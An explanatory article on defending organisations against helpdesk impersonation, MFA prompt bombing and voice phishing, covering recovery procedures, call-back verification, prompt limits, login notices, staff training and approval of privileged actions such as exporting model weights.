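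An in-person check forces an impostor to show their face and risk arrest. IDPro, a professional association for people who work on digital identity, notes in its guidance on recovery that physical checks are still open to fraud but are much harder to attack at scale.

| Proof | Stops | What an attacker can find or fake | Cost to someone who is locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | Callers who have done no research | Answers from leaks and social media | A minute, if they remember the answers |
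| Employee number | Callers with only public information | Numbers from badges, documents or mailboxes | A minute, if they have the number |
| Manager's confirmation | Callers the manager can expose | The manager's identity or a careless yes | Waiting for the manager |
| Video call with a document | Callers who look nothing like the employee | Documents and, with more effort, live video | Several minutes, a camera and a document |
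| Code to an existing device | Callers who know only facts | The phone number, or the code itself by deceiving the owner | Little, but impossible without the device |
| Spare security key | Callers who don't have the key | Little, apart from stealing the key and its PIN | Fetching the key |
| Attendance in person | Remote callers | A badge or document, at personal risk | Travel, perhaps a day or more |

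Organisations can combine these proofs. For accounts at the middle of its three assurance levels, NIST lets the owner regain access in one of three ways: by supplying two recovery codes obtained by different methods, by supplying one code and logging in with a remaining authenticator, or by repeating the identity check from when the account was opened. A recovery code may be a *saved recovery code*, which the owner prints out and keeps, or one that the organisation sends to an address on record or to a trusted friend. A saved recovery code has at least 64 random bits, or about 18 quintillion possible values, which is too many to guess.

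The same recovery options apply to most accounts at NIST's highest level, where the login must be phishing-resistant. The exception is an account whose owner originally proved their identity on site. That owner must match the biometric sample taken then. Other owners may log in with a phishing-resistant key, yet recover the account with two codes that a caller could persuade them to read out. NIST partly offsets this weakness by requiring a notice of every recovery, which for these accounts must also go by post.

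NIST lets organisations use other methods, such as a conversation with a support agent, but only after they have documented a risk analysis. An organisation that has never written down why its helpdesk's questions are good enough would not meet this standard.

### A field test of requests by phone

In 2007 the US Treasury's tax inspectorate tested how Internal Revenue Service employees respond to such calls. Its callers asked 102 people, including managers and a contractor, to give their username and temporarily change their password to one the caller suggested. Sixty-one of them (60%, with a margin of error from about 50% to 69%) complied, according to *Asking for Passwords* (Schneier, 2007).

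The test is old, and its subjects were employees changing their own passwords, not helpdesk agents. They were more like the people Twitter's attackers called than like the agents at Clorox's helpdesk. Helpdesk agents reset strangers' accounts all day and should have a procedure for it, which might make them more careful or just faster. The test also didn't compare procedures, so we can't use it to estimate how much a second check or a waiting period would have reduced the 60%.

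The advice from NIST, Okta, the FBI and CISA, and the British centre doesn't give that figure either. The case for the procedure below therefore rests on how known attacks worked, and no measurement cited here shows how many impostors it would stop.

A company can test its own helpdesk by hiring people to call and ask for resets on accounts whose owners have agreed to take part. If none of 60 independent test calls succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 5%, by the 3/*n* rule. The testers need to prepare as real attackers do, or the result will show only that the helpdesk can stop unprepared callers.

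### A stricter procedure for approvers

Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant told CyberScoop that deceiving people in live conversation takes a lot of time, so attackers do it when they expect a significant return. Someone who can approve changes to administrator rights or the export of model weights is worth that effort, while an ordinary employee is usually worth it only as a first step towards someone else. A slower reset procedure therefore makes sense for the small group of approvers and for the administrators who could reset their accounts.

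1. No agent can reset an approver's account during a phone call, because the helpdesk's software doesn't allow it. The agent records the request and directs the caller to the recovery process.
2. The approver logs in with a spare security key or attends in person. If neither is possible, a member of the security team compares their face with a photograph on file in a video call, and the approver also supplies a saved recovery code.
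3. Unless the approver used a spare key, a second staff member makes a separate check before the system opens enrolment.
4. The system notifies every device and address on the account, along with the approver's manager and another approver. The notice includes a simple way to stop the reset.
5. The new authenticator works for ordinary logins, but for at least one full working day it can't approve privileged actions, enrol other authenticators or change the addresses that receive notices.

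The second staff member is useful only if their judgement is partly independent. Suppose each of two people would wrongly accept one impostor in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in 100. But if the second person reads a note saying "identity verified" and goes along with 80% of the first person's wrong acceptances, eight impostors in 100 get through. The second person should do a different check, such as speaking to the manager, before hearing what the first concluded.

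A reset needs both a notice and a waiting period, so that the real approver can see that someone is replacing their authenticator and has time to stop it. At Clorox, the attacker went from the first employee's account to a privileged one within hours, so a notice alone might have arrived too late. A waiting period would only have postponed the attack if the approver had not been notified.

NIST says that recovery may involve extended waiting times, but its recovery rules don't set a length. The wait of one working day is a judgement, meant to cover a night's sleep and a busy morning. A longer wait would catch more attacks but would also keep more real approvers from working.

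The main weakness of a waiting period is that the reset goes through if nobody objects. The approver may be on a long flight or on holiday, which an attacker can learn from an automatic email reply. The attacker may also have stolen the phone that receives the notices. Sending the notice to the approver's manager and another approver reduces this risk. For the most dangerous permissions, a company can also block the new authenticator from approving anything until another approver has spoken to the person and confirmed the reset.

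None of this protects against an administrator who can switch off the waiting period. The Okta attackers changed login policies once they had a Super Administrator's account, so changes to the recovery rules need the same protection as the privileged actions those rules guard.

### Lockouts, and agents who have to be quick

A strict recovery procedure locks some honest people out of their accounts. IDPro gives the extreme example of Reddit, where a user who has forgotten their password and lost both their MFA devices and their backup codes loses the account for good. That may be acceptable for a hobby account, but a company can't permanently lock out the person who approves its emergency repairs.

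The working time lost to a strict reset procedure depends mostly on how many people it covers. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 50 of whom are approvers, and each person loses all their authenticators once every five years. If each lockout takes up a working day, the company would lose 2,000 working days a year by applying the procedure to everyone, but only ten by applying it just to approvers. These numbers are invented, but the difference will be large at any company where few people are approvers.

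A spare key further reduces disruption. An approver who loses a phone can keep approving with the spare key during the waiting period, because the wait applies only to the new authenticator. If an approver loses every authenticator, another approver can take over for a day. The company needs enough approvers to provide this cover. Otherwise, staff will press for exceptions whenever something is urgent, and an impostor can also claim urgency.

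Helpdesks often judge their agents on how quickly they finish calls and how satisfied the callers are. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 reset requests a year and one of them comes from an impostor. Five extra minutes of checking per call would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. The extra checks would lower the agent's ratings all year and annoy 1,999 honest callers in order to stop one attack, and nobody might ever notice that the attack had failed.

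In a transcript from the Clorox complaint, reproduced in Freezenet's *Clorox Hacked Using Sophisticated Technique of Asking for Passwords*, a helpdesk agent is courteous and helpful to an impostor. The agent apologises for a long hold, reads out a new password made from the company's name and "123", and offers to stay on the line while the caller tries it. The transcript doesn't show whether the agent had a time target, but the agent acts as someone would if satisfying the caller were the only goal.

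Outsourcing can make the incentives worse. When Cognizant's agents made mistakes, Clorox suffered most of the immediate damage, and the two companies are now in court over who should pay. The FBI and CISA say Scattered Spider targets contracted helpdesks. A company that uses one can write the required checks into the contract, exempt approvers' resets from speed targets, and listen to a sample of recorded calls. It can also keep approvers' resets in-house, which is practical if there are only ten a year.

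## Calling back on a number recorded beforehand

*Call-back verification* means ending the contact and calling the supposed requester on a number recorded beforehand. Helpdesk agents can't be sure who is calling them, but when they call back they at least know which number they are reaching. Finance departments use the same check against fake invoices. Wells Fargo's *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape* advises staff who get an email changing a supplier's bank details to phone their usual contact on the number in their own system, because a reply to the email might go to the fraudster. Google Cloud gives helpdesks similar advice for high-risk account changes.

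### Calling a supposed employee

Suppose someone phones a helpdesk, gives an employee's name and asks for a new password. The agent should take these steps:

1. Write down the request, say that the helpdesk will call back, and hang up. Putting the caller on hold isn't enough, because the agent would return to the same unknown person.
2. Look up the employee's number in a protected record, meaning one that neither the caller nor the agent can edit. Ignore any number that the caller offers or that appears on the phone's display or in an email signature.
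3. Call that number and ask an open question, such as whether the employee has asked the helpdesk for anything today. The employee has to state the request unprompted. If the agent asks "did you want your password reset?", a busy person may say yes without thinking.
4. Continue only if the answer matches the request. If the employee knows nothing about it, refuse the request and tell the security team.
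5. Log the number dialled, the time, the answer and the decision.

If nobody answers, the request waits. If the employee later rings the helpdesk, the agent has to hang up and call the recorded number again, as with any other incoming call.

A successful call-back proves that whoever answered controls the recorded line and knows about the request. This is only indirect evidence that the person is the employee, and it doesn't show whether the request is a good idea.

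### When the caller claims to be from IT

An employee who gets a call from a supposed IT worker can use the same method in reverse. The employee hangs up, calls the helpdesk on a number they already have, such as the one on their badge, and asks whether IT has any open work on their account. The agent should describe the work before the employee does. The helpdesk needs to log its outgoing calls, or the agent will have to guess.

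In *The call that comes from your own IT desk*, Carl Heaton (2026), a technology consultant in Sheffield, proposes a simpler rule under which IT never rings anyone to ask them to log in, so employees can hang up on every such call and ring the number they have. He also says companies should promise employees they will never be in trouble for hanging up on IT. The rule works only if the real IT staff follow it, because a few genuine calls of this kind would teach employees to expect them.

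Employees had many occasions to use such a rule in 2026. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion group that Google tracks as UNC6671. By May, the group had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and Britain. Its hired callers often ring employees' personal mobiles, pose as IT staff and say that the company is making everyone switch to passkeys or update their MFA. They send the employee to a fake login page, relay the password and second factor to the real site, and immediately register their own device on the account.

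Calling an employee's personal phone bypasses the company's security tools and keeps the employee away from the usual support channels. UNC6671, a group that uses this method, received more than $10 million in Bitcoin between January and May, according to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions*.

The number on the phone's display can't confirm that a call is from the helpdesk. PYMNTS's *Hackers Spoof IT Helpdesk Numbers to Steal Enterprise Cloud Data* quotes an August update in which Google found that the callers had spoofed the real helpdesk's number in some recent cases. RH-ISAC's *Extortion in the Enterprise*, written for retail and hospitality companies, also describes false caller-ID names. Spoofing changes what the employee's phone displays but doesn't divert outgoing calls, so an employee who hangs up and dials the helpdesk will normally reach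 the real one, even if the fake call displayed the same number.

Microsoft (2026) describes similar calls to personal phones since May, sometimes with a link sent by text message. In some cases the attacker started a login on their own device and persuaded the employee to enter the resulting code on Microsoft's genuine login page, which logged in the attacker's device. A security key would not stop this attack, because the employee is on the real site and the key works normally. Microsoft recommends switching off this login method wherever a company doesn't need it. Hanging up and calling the helpdesk before entering the code would also stop the attack.

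Employees have little time to repair a mistake. In one intrusion, the attacker opened Microsoft's approval-management service three minutes after the first login attempt. This may have exposed any approval processes that the employee's account could reach. Microsoft found that the employee's memory of the call was sometimes the only evidence of how an intrusion began. A prompt call to the real helpdesk would give the company that evidence in time to act on it.

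Microsoft and Google are probably describing some of the same people. Microsoft attributes the calls to several groups, including one that it believes split from BlackFile and now uses the name Helix. Google thinks the same group is behind both names, though it also considers splinter groups plausible.

*Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group, UNC3753, targeted dozens of American law firms and other professional and financial companies between January and May. Its callers pose as IT support, persuade employees to share their screens or install remote-control software, and then steal files, so the group needs no fake login page. In one case the attacker spoke to the same employee five times over three days, which gave the employee plenty of time to ring the real helpdesk.

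In a few incidents possibly linked to the same group, people posing as technicians walked into offices and tried to copy data onto USB drives. Reams and colleagues recommend confirming with the helpdesk dispatcher or the technician's employer that every visit matches a scheduled work order. This applies the call-back principle to visitors. The telephone campaigns have continued, and Unit 42's *Dialing for Data* (2026), published in late November, covers voice phishing and extortion against healthcare and financial organisations.

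### How a call-back can fail

The recorded number may already belong to the attacker. Someone could ring the helpdesk to "update" an employee's phone number, then ring again for a reset and answer the call-back. According to Clorox's complaint, the caller got the helpdesk to change the number that received an account's text-message codes. Changing a recorded number should therefore require as much proof as resetting a password.

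The record should also keep the old number and the date of the change, and agents should keep calling the old number for perhaps 30 days. A day or two seems too short, since Microsoft found signs that some attackers had registered an authenticator app days before they used it. Notice of the change should go to the old phone as well as by email, because UNC6671 deletes security alerts from mailboxes it has taken over, according to Google's August update.

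An attacker can also hijack a number without changing the record, by persuading the phone company to move the number to another SIM card. Many phone companies let customers lock their numbers against such transfers, and an employer can ask its approvers to do this. For an approver's account, the agent should also call a second number, such as the approver's desk phone or their manager's number.

Call forwarding sends the agent's call to another phone, and the agent may hear nothing unusual. The risk is greatest when the recorded number rings in an app such as Microsoft Teams, because an attacker who has taken over the employee's login may be able to answer or forward the call. The protected record should contain a number that doesn't depend on the company login, and the company should block forwarding from its own phones to outside numbers.

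A caller who claims to have lost the phone is asking the agent to skip the call-back. Many honest callers have lost their phones, so the claim is hard to dismiss, but the agent should ring the recorded number anyway. If the real employee answers and has not lost the phone, the attack has failed. If nobody answers, the agent still doesn't know whether the caller is honest and should move to the stricter recovery procedure, in which an approver uses a spare key or attends in person. The agent should never accept a new number from the caller instead.

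The hardest failure to detect is a call-back that reaches the right person after someone has deceived them. An employee may sincerely confirm a request for a new authenticator because a fake IT worker told them to make it. The agent should ask why the employee needs the change and whether anyone told them to ask for it. If someone did, the agent has to call that person too, on the number recorded for them, before doing anything. Messages from a colleague's account don't count as confirmation, since Microsoft saw attackers send passkey requests over Teams from accounts they had already taken over. For the same reason, a phone call is safer than confirmation through a known company email address, the other option in Google Cloud's advice.

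### Cloned voices and the Arup fraud

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer and mentioned a secret transaction. According to Hong Kong police, the employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

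The employee did look for confirmation, but in a meeting the fraudsters had arranged. A call to the finance chief on a number recorded beforehand would probably have reached the real person, however convincing the faces on the screen were.

Recent experiments suggest that people are poor at verifying a voice by ear. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners. For each judgement, a listener heard a short, genuine recording of one of 100 public figures, then a second short recording, and decided whether both came from the same person. When the second recording was a clone, it had been made with a commercial text-to-speech system.

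| What the second recording was | Share of answers that it was the same person |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| The same person on another occasion | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else of the same sex, age bracket and accent group | 26% |

Listeners accepted 59% of clones, almost as often as they accepted the real person speaking on another occasion (69%). Suppose half the calls to a helpdesk come from real employees and half from attackers with clones. If agents judged voices as these listeners did, only 54% of the callers they accepted would be real employees (0.69 ÷ (0.69 + 0.59)). The agents would also reject 31% of the real employees.

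*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that people took a clone for the real speaker in about four comparisons out of five, and recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about three times in five. The two studies used different recordings and listeners, so the lower match rate in the later one doesn't mean cloning has got worse.

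People who know the speaker well may do better. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener did not correctly name the first speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) also used unfamiliar voices, and notes that people's memory of a partner's or friend's voice is probably much more robust. A manager might therefore notice a bad clone of someone on their team. A helpdesk agent has usually never met the caller, so the experiments are a fairly good guide to what the agent can do, although they used short recordings rather than conversations.

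Attackers are using synthetic media. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reports a survey by the research company Gartner in which 41% of corporate security chiefs had faced deepfake attacks in the past year. That figure doesn't measure how often the attacks succeeded.

Many callers don't need a cloned voice. The theft of more than six million people's data from Odido, a Dutch phone company, began with a call to a customer support agent and a fake login page. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Dutch police later released a reconstruction with the hacker's real voice and asked the public to identify him. Software that detects synthetic speech would not have flagged that call.

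A call-back works equally well against a real voice and a perfect clone, because the agent hangs up and rings the recorded number instead of trying to recognise the caller. A clone is useful only if the attacker also controls the recorded line, where it would help them sound like the person the agent expects.

### Whether call-backs prevent fraud

Payment fraud offers the most evidence on call-backs, because companies have long used them to check changes to bank details. In business email compromise, someone poses as a supplier or executive by email, often to redirect a payment. The Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for corporate finance staff, found that this fraud affected 74% of organisations in 2025.

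AFP also describes an organisation that sent three payments totalling $150,000 after what looked like a routine request from a supplier, and recovered only $915. In several incidents it describes, staff bypassed their employer's call-back procedure.

These cases are evidence that call-backs were missing when frauds succeeded, which is weaker than evidence that call-backs prevent fraud. A fair test also has to count the frauds that failed. Suppose criminals make 1,000 fraudulent requests, staff call back on 200 of them, and 10% succeed whether or not staff call back. Then 80 frauds succeed without a call-back and 20 with one. An investigator who studied only the successes would find that 80% lacked a call-back, and might wrongly conclude that calling back would have stopped them.

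Practitioners report progress, but their reports don't isolate the effect of calling back. In Finextra's *New treasury pro survey shows fraud's penetration into US financial services*, a banker at Truist credits better checks on changed payment details, and singles out account verification services, which check a bank account's details without anyone phoning the supplier. RH-ISAC reports that many retail and hospitality companies improved their defences against fake IT calls by combining new policies, staff education, analysis of call logs and changes to MFA settings. It gives no figures, and the combination makes it impossible to tell how much any one measure contributed.

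The case for call-backs therefore rests mainly on how they work. An attacker who controls only the incoming call can't answer the outgoing one. That argument is strong, but it applies only when staff make the call. Suppose they skip it for one impostor in five, and it fails for one in 50 of the rest because of a hijacked line or a deceived colleague. About 22% of impostors would then get past the check (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.216). Preventing all those failures would reduce this only to 20%, whereas ensuring that staff always made the call would reduce it to 2%.

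These rates are invented, but AFP's cases suggest that skipped calls are a real problem. A helpdesk can reduce them by keeping the reset tool locked until the phone system has recorded an answered call to the number on file, though the agent would still have to judge the answer.

A company could measure the benefit by hiring test callers and randomly assigning their requests to agents with and without this lock. If 30% of test callers succeeded without the lock and 3% with it, 50 calls to each group would yield about 15 successes without the lock and one or two with it, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

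## Limiting prompts, acting on refusals and training staff

A call-back can stop an impostor who has to ask a person for something, but an attacker who sends push prompts asks only the account's owner. The owner may refuse a prompt during the night and go back to sleep. The attacker still has the password and can try again the next night unless the refusal triggers a response.

### Acting on a refused prompt

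A prompt for a login the owner didn't start usually means somebody else knows the password. NIST tells organisations not to require scheduled password changes, but requires them to force a change when there is evidence of compromise. A refused prompt should count as evidence once the owner confirms that the login wasn't theirs.

The response could run as follows:

1. The server rejects the login and asks the owner, in the same app, whether they had just tried to sign in. This weeds out slips of the thumb and mail programs renewing an expired session.
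2. If the owner says no, the server stops accepting the old password. The owner sets a new one on a computer the company trusts, because malware on their usual computer may have stolen the old one.
3. The server ends all the account's open sessions, and security staff remove any authenticator the owner doesn't recognise.
4. Staff look up where the login came from and search for other accounts that the same source has tried.

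The last two steps matter because a new password doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* recommends a similar clean-up, including a check of related accounts.

At the rates in the University of California records described earlier, a company whose 10,000 employees each log in twice a day would see about 19 refusals and 740 unanswered prompts daily. Staff could probably follow up every refusal, but they would have to ignore most unanswered prompts unless there was a second sign of trouble, such as an unfamiliar device or several prompts in a row.

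### How many prompts to allow

NIST also recommends a reasonable limit on the rate of prompts, or on the total since the last successful login, but leaves the number to each organisation. Ping Identity's *Configuring a limit push notifications rule*, a guide for administrators of its login service, gives an example that counts consecutive prompts the user refuses or ignores within 24 hours. After five, the user must log in with a security key for the next 20 minutes. After ten, the user needs a biometric check or number matching, and after 15 the service blocks the user for 20 minutes. A successful login resets the count.

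The repeated-prompt formula shows what different limits achieve if a person approves 1% of unexpected prompts, Microsoft's figure for a first request.

| Limit | Prompts the attacker can send | Chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 in a night | 63% |
| Five an hour | 40 in eight hours | 33% |
| 15 in total | 15 | 14% |
| Five in total | 5 | 5% |
| Three in total | 3 | 3% |
| Five between successful logins, with one such login a day | 100 in 20 working days | 63% |

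An hourly limit on prompts is weak against an attacker who can keep trying all night. A limit that resets at each successful login is less strict than it looks, because the account owner resets it every morning by logging in for work. After a month, the attacker has sent as many prompts as they could have sent in one night without a limit. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger a password change, so that the attacker can't send more prompts with the stolen password.

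Even a limit of five would come too late for many victims, since most of the Duo users who accepted a fraudulent prompt had received five or fewer. A limit of two or three would be better, and it would be only a small inconvenience to honest users if they could switch to a security key after missing a couple of prompts. Per-account limits also don't stop an attacker who sends one prompt to each of 100 people, so the company has to count prompts by source as well.

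No usable limit stops a timed attack, which often succeeds on the first attempt.

JumpCloud's *Push bombing mitigation* describes another kind of limit, a cap on how many prompts for the same application can be unanswered at once. In a concurrent-login attack, though, the cap might hold back the owner's prompt if the attacker's arrived first. The owner would then see one prompt when they expected one, without the extra prompts that were the only clue in some of the HIENA attacks.

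### Lockouts that an attacker causes on purpose

An attacker who knows an approver's password can send prompts until the system locks the approver out. In Ping Identity's example the lockout lasts 20 minutes, and the attacker could presumably then cause another. This is a nuisance for most employees, but it is more serious if the approver is the only person on duty who can cancel a dangerous request, or if requests pass to a less careful deputy when the approver is unavailable.

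A lockout also makes a fraudulent call to the helpdesk more believable. The caller claims to be the approver and complains of strange notifications and a blocked account, and the agent finds both in the records. It is unclear whether any group has staged a lockout for this purpose, though the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) passes on a warning that criminals have been asking helpdesks for resets since at least early 2022.

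The helpdesk agent's screen should show why the account is locked. If the owner has refused fifteen prompts, someone else probably has the password. The agent should therefore be more suspicious than usual of a reset request in the next few hours and follow the stricter recovery procedure, however well the caller describes the problem.

Blocking push prompts without blocking the person is better still. The first step in Ping Identity's example does this by requiring a security key. An approver who has a key can keep working, but the attacker can't continue without one. For approvers without a key, the server could accept logins from company-managed computers and refuse those from unfamiliar devices.

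### Rules that link many prompts to one approval

Limits on prompts take effect before anyone approves one, while detection rules search the login records for signs that an attack has succeeded. In *Everything is Yes*, Brodsky published two such rules for customers of Okta, where he was a director of systems engineering.

The first rule groups the records by user and login session. For each group lasting less than ten minutes, it counts the prompts, approvals and failures, and flags any group with more than three prompts and at least one approval. The second rule, for an older version of Okta's software, flags a user if there are more than twice as many prompts as approvals within about ten minutes.

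If an employee receives four prompts in five minutes and approves the last, both rules flag the login. If the employee receives three prompts and approves one, only the second rule flags it. Neither rule flags a single prompt that the employee approves at once, so both miss a caller persuasive enough to need only one. They also miss prompts spread over a night at long intervals, which a daily count of each user's refusals would catch.

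Brodsky warns that each company will have to adjust the rules to remove false alarms, and suggests checking whether the login came from a new device or internet address. He gives no figures for how many attacks the rules catch or how often they are wrong.

By the time either rule detects an approval, the attacker is logged in and may need only minutes to do damage, so an alert that waits for an analyst is of limited use. Brodsky suggests the alert could automatically make the user log in with a different type of authenticator. For an approver's account, the system should also end the session and suspend any approvals given during it.

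The rules also label cases in which the user refused or ignored every prompt. Companies should send alerts for repeated refusals too, because they reveal a stolen password before the attacker has got in.

### What people do with a login notice

Many services email the owner about an unusual login and leave the owner to decide what to do. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* tested this on 229 people in the United States who thought they were in a study of how people rotate shapes in their heads. Each created an account on the study's website. A week later, 110 logged in again and received an email about their own login. The other 119 had not logged in but received the same kind of email, which described a login from California using Chrome on Windows. The researchers then waited two days.

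Nobody in the first group changed their password, which was correct. In the second group, 26 people (22%) did, with a margin of error from about 15% to 30%. Most of the rest understood the basic message, since 79% of the second group realised that the email reported a new login. Some said they had reacted without much thought (13%) or had suspected that the email was a fraud (12%). Others didn't understand it, were tired of such notices or didn't know what to do.

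The rate was probably lower because the account was worth little to its owners, although only seven people gave that as their reason. An employee might take more care over a work account, but a company that relies on staff to read a notice and change their own passwords should expect that many won't.

The experiment can't show which wording works best, because everyone received the same design. When asked later, people who had changed their password rated the location, device and other details as more helpful than those who had not. The details may have persuaded them, or people who were already paying attention may have found the details more useful.

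In *Was This You?*, presented in 2025, Sahin, Sahin and Li compared more designs but did not measure behaviour. They collected notices from 21 popular websites and interviewed 20 Americans, who each assembled a notice from the parts they liked. Fifteen wanted an alarming subject line, and 17 wanted the notice to give the specific reason it was sent, such as a new device. All 20 included the device, location, date and time. Sixteen opposed buttons because they couldn't see where a button would take them.

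Twelve interviewees remembered a notice about a malicious login, and all 12 said they had changed their password afterwards. The contrast with 22% is a good reason not to treat stated preferences as predictions, although the interviews concerned real accounts and people may remember best the notices they acted on. No wording in either study has been shown to change what people do. A company could test this by sending two versions to randomly chosen groups of staff. About 190 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 22% to 35%.

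Until someone runs that test, a design that requires less of the account owner is safer. A "this wasn't me" button inside the login app avoids the worry about links in emails, and the server can force a password change as soon as the owner presses it.

### Training by email and training for calls

Companies commonly train staff by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. The best recent test of this is in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analyses eight monthly rounds of fake emails sent in 2023 to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. The hospital system had randomly assigned the employees to four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

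Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Click rates varied far more by email, from 1.8% for a fake password problem to 30.8% for a supposed change to holiday policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The lessons may have failed partly because few people read them. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it, but they may already have been more careful.

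Smaller experiments have been more encouraging. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student thesis that pooled studies from 2015 to 2021, found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium effect. Ho and colleagues point out that laboratory volunteers may spend many minutes on training that employees close immediately.

The results of an email trial may not predict how people behave on the telephone. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson note that people in a live conversation feel pressure to answer quickly, without the time to think that an email allows. A caller can also respond to doubts. However, a single click counts as failure in a phishing test, whereas a caller often needs the employee to take several steps, and the employee could stop at any of them. Lessons about links and sender addresses are of little use once the employee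 is talking to someone.

Measurements from ordinary companies are inconclusive. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon found median click rates of 2% in phone simulations and 1.4% in email simulations. The phone category includes text messages, and Verizon had trouble finding companies that ran voice simulations.

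*Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, reports the most relevant trial, which is small. Four students phoned 48 researchers at a Dutch university, claimed that the researchers' computers were sending spam, and asked them to install a program. One or two weeks earlier, some of the staff had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests and report incidents.

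| When staff received the material | Complied with the caller |
|---|---|
| Never, or could not remember it | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| One week before | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks before | 6 of 11 (55%) |

The leaflet appeared to work very well for a week and then stop working, but the one-week result depends on 11 people. If the leaflet had no effect, a gap as large as that between 46% and 9% would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers also moved people who had forgotten the material into the untrained group, so the comparison favours those who had paid attention to it.

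A larger experiment tested warnings given just before a call. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, had 240 people play employees of an invented company and take a call from an AI system that tried to get confidential information. Of those given no warning, 77% disclosed it, compared with 33% of those given the most explicit warning. The participants had no real secrets to protect, so the percentages may not carry over to a workplace.

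Both trials suggest that a warning helps while it is fresh. This is a problem for helpdesks, because an agent who sees the same warning before every reset will soon stop reading it. In CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée advises that one round of training is not enough and that repeating the same message is also ineffective. Occasional test calls, each with a different story, would fit that advice, though neither trial tested them.

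### Training people to report

Training may be more useful for getting employees to report attacks than for preventing mistakes. If an attacker calls 20 employees and each has a 10% chance of being deceived, the attacker has an 88% chance of deceiving at least one. If training lowers each employee's risk by 1.7 percentage points, as in the San Diego study, that chance is still 82%.

Reporting works the other way round, because the company needs only one person to do it. If each of the 20 has a 2% chance of reporting the call, the security team has a 33% chance of hearing about it. If each person's chance rises to 10%, the team's rises to 88%. The rates are invented and the calculation assumes that employees act independently, but it shows why a modest improvement in reporting can be worth more than a modest one in spotting fraud.

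Some evidence for this comes from email. *A Serious Game for Simulating Cyberattacks to Teach Cybersecurity* (2023) summarises a study of more than 14,000 employees at one company, in which phishing exercises combined with voluntary training made people more likely to fall for later attacks. The study also found that employees' reports could be an efficient way to detect phishing in a large organisation. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, and they caution that extra reports, including false ones, take up security staff's time.

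Employee reports are most useful against an attacker who contacts many people. If the third employee reports a call within minutes, the security team can warn the rest and block the fake login page. If the attacker calls only one carefully chosen approver, that person may not report it, or may report it only after the damage is done. Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them, as may have happened at Twitter in 2020.

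A company that wants staff to report attacks can keep the training short. It can give them one number to ring or one button to press, and promise not to punish anyone for reporting late or for having already approved the request. In its test calls, it should record how many people reported and how soon the first report arrived, as well as how many were deceived.

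## What changes when the request is for a privileged action

Most of the defences described so far protect people approving their own logins, and some do much less when one person has to approve another's request. In the example used here, an engineer at an AI company asks to copy the weights of an unreleased model to a computer outside the company. Ten senior employees can approve such exports, and the company has to decide how many to ask and what to show them. A mistaken approval is permanent, because the company can't take back a copy once someone else has it.

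### Login defences applied to a colleague's request

Number matching works for logins because one person can see both the login screen and the phone. When the engineer requests an export and a colleague approves it, the number appears on her screen, so she has to send it to him by chat or read it to him on a call. An impostor using her account can do the same. A correct number proves only that the approver has been in touch with whoever filed the request. Exchanging the number may even help the impostor, because it feels like a security check to the approver.

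The company could instead put the number on the page that describes the request. The approver would have to open that page to find the number, so he couldn't approve straight from a notification or confuse two open requests. He could still type the number without reading the rest of the page.

A security key proves who approved, but its signature normally doesn't cover the details of the export. The key signs a challenge, and a designer can compute that challenge from the details of the request so that nobody can reuse the signature for a different file. This doesn't help an approver who has misunderstood the request, and most security keys have no screen for checking it.

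For privileged actions, the company should limit how many requests each person can file, rather than how many prompts each approver receives, because an approver's queue fills up with other people's requests. When an approver refuses an export as suspicious, security staff should check the requester's account, since an intruder may be using it.

Call-back verification is more useful, though it can't expose a dishonest engineer. If an intruder filed the request from the engineer's account, a call to her recorded number reaches the engineer, who knows nothing about it. The approver should ask her to name the file and the destination without prompting, because she could also answer "yes, that's mine" about a request that someone altered after she filed it.

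Waiting periods become practical. Nobody will wait a day to read their email, but an export of model weights usually can wait, and the delay gives other people time to object.

The display also matters far more, because the approver can't answer from memory as someone logging in can, and reading the screen carefully won't help if the information on it is false.

### What Bybit's signers saw and what they signed

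On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, after three of its executives approved the transaction that let them in. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, describes it as an apparently routine transfer that Ben Zhou, the chief executive, and two colleagues had to sign. Bybit made such transfers every two or three weeks to move money from its offline "cold" wallet to the wallet it used for daily business, according to the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias.

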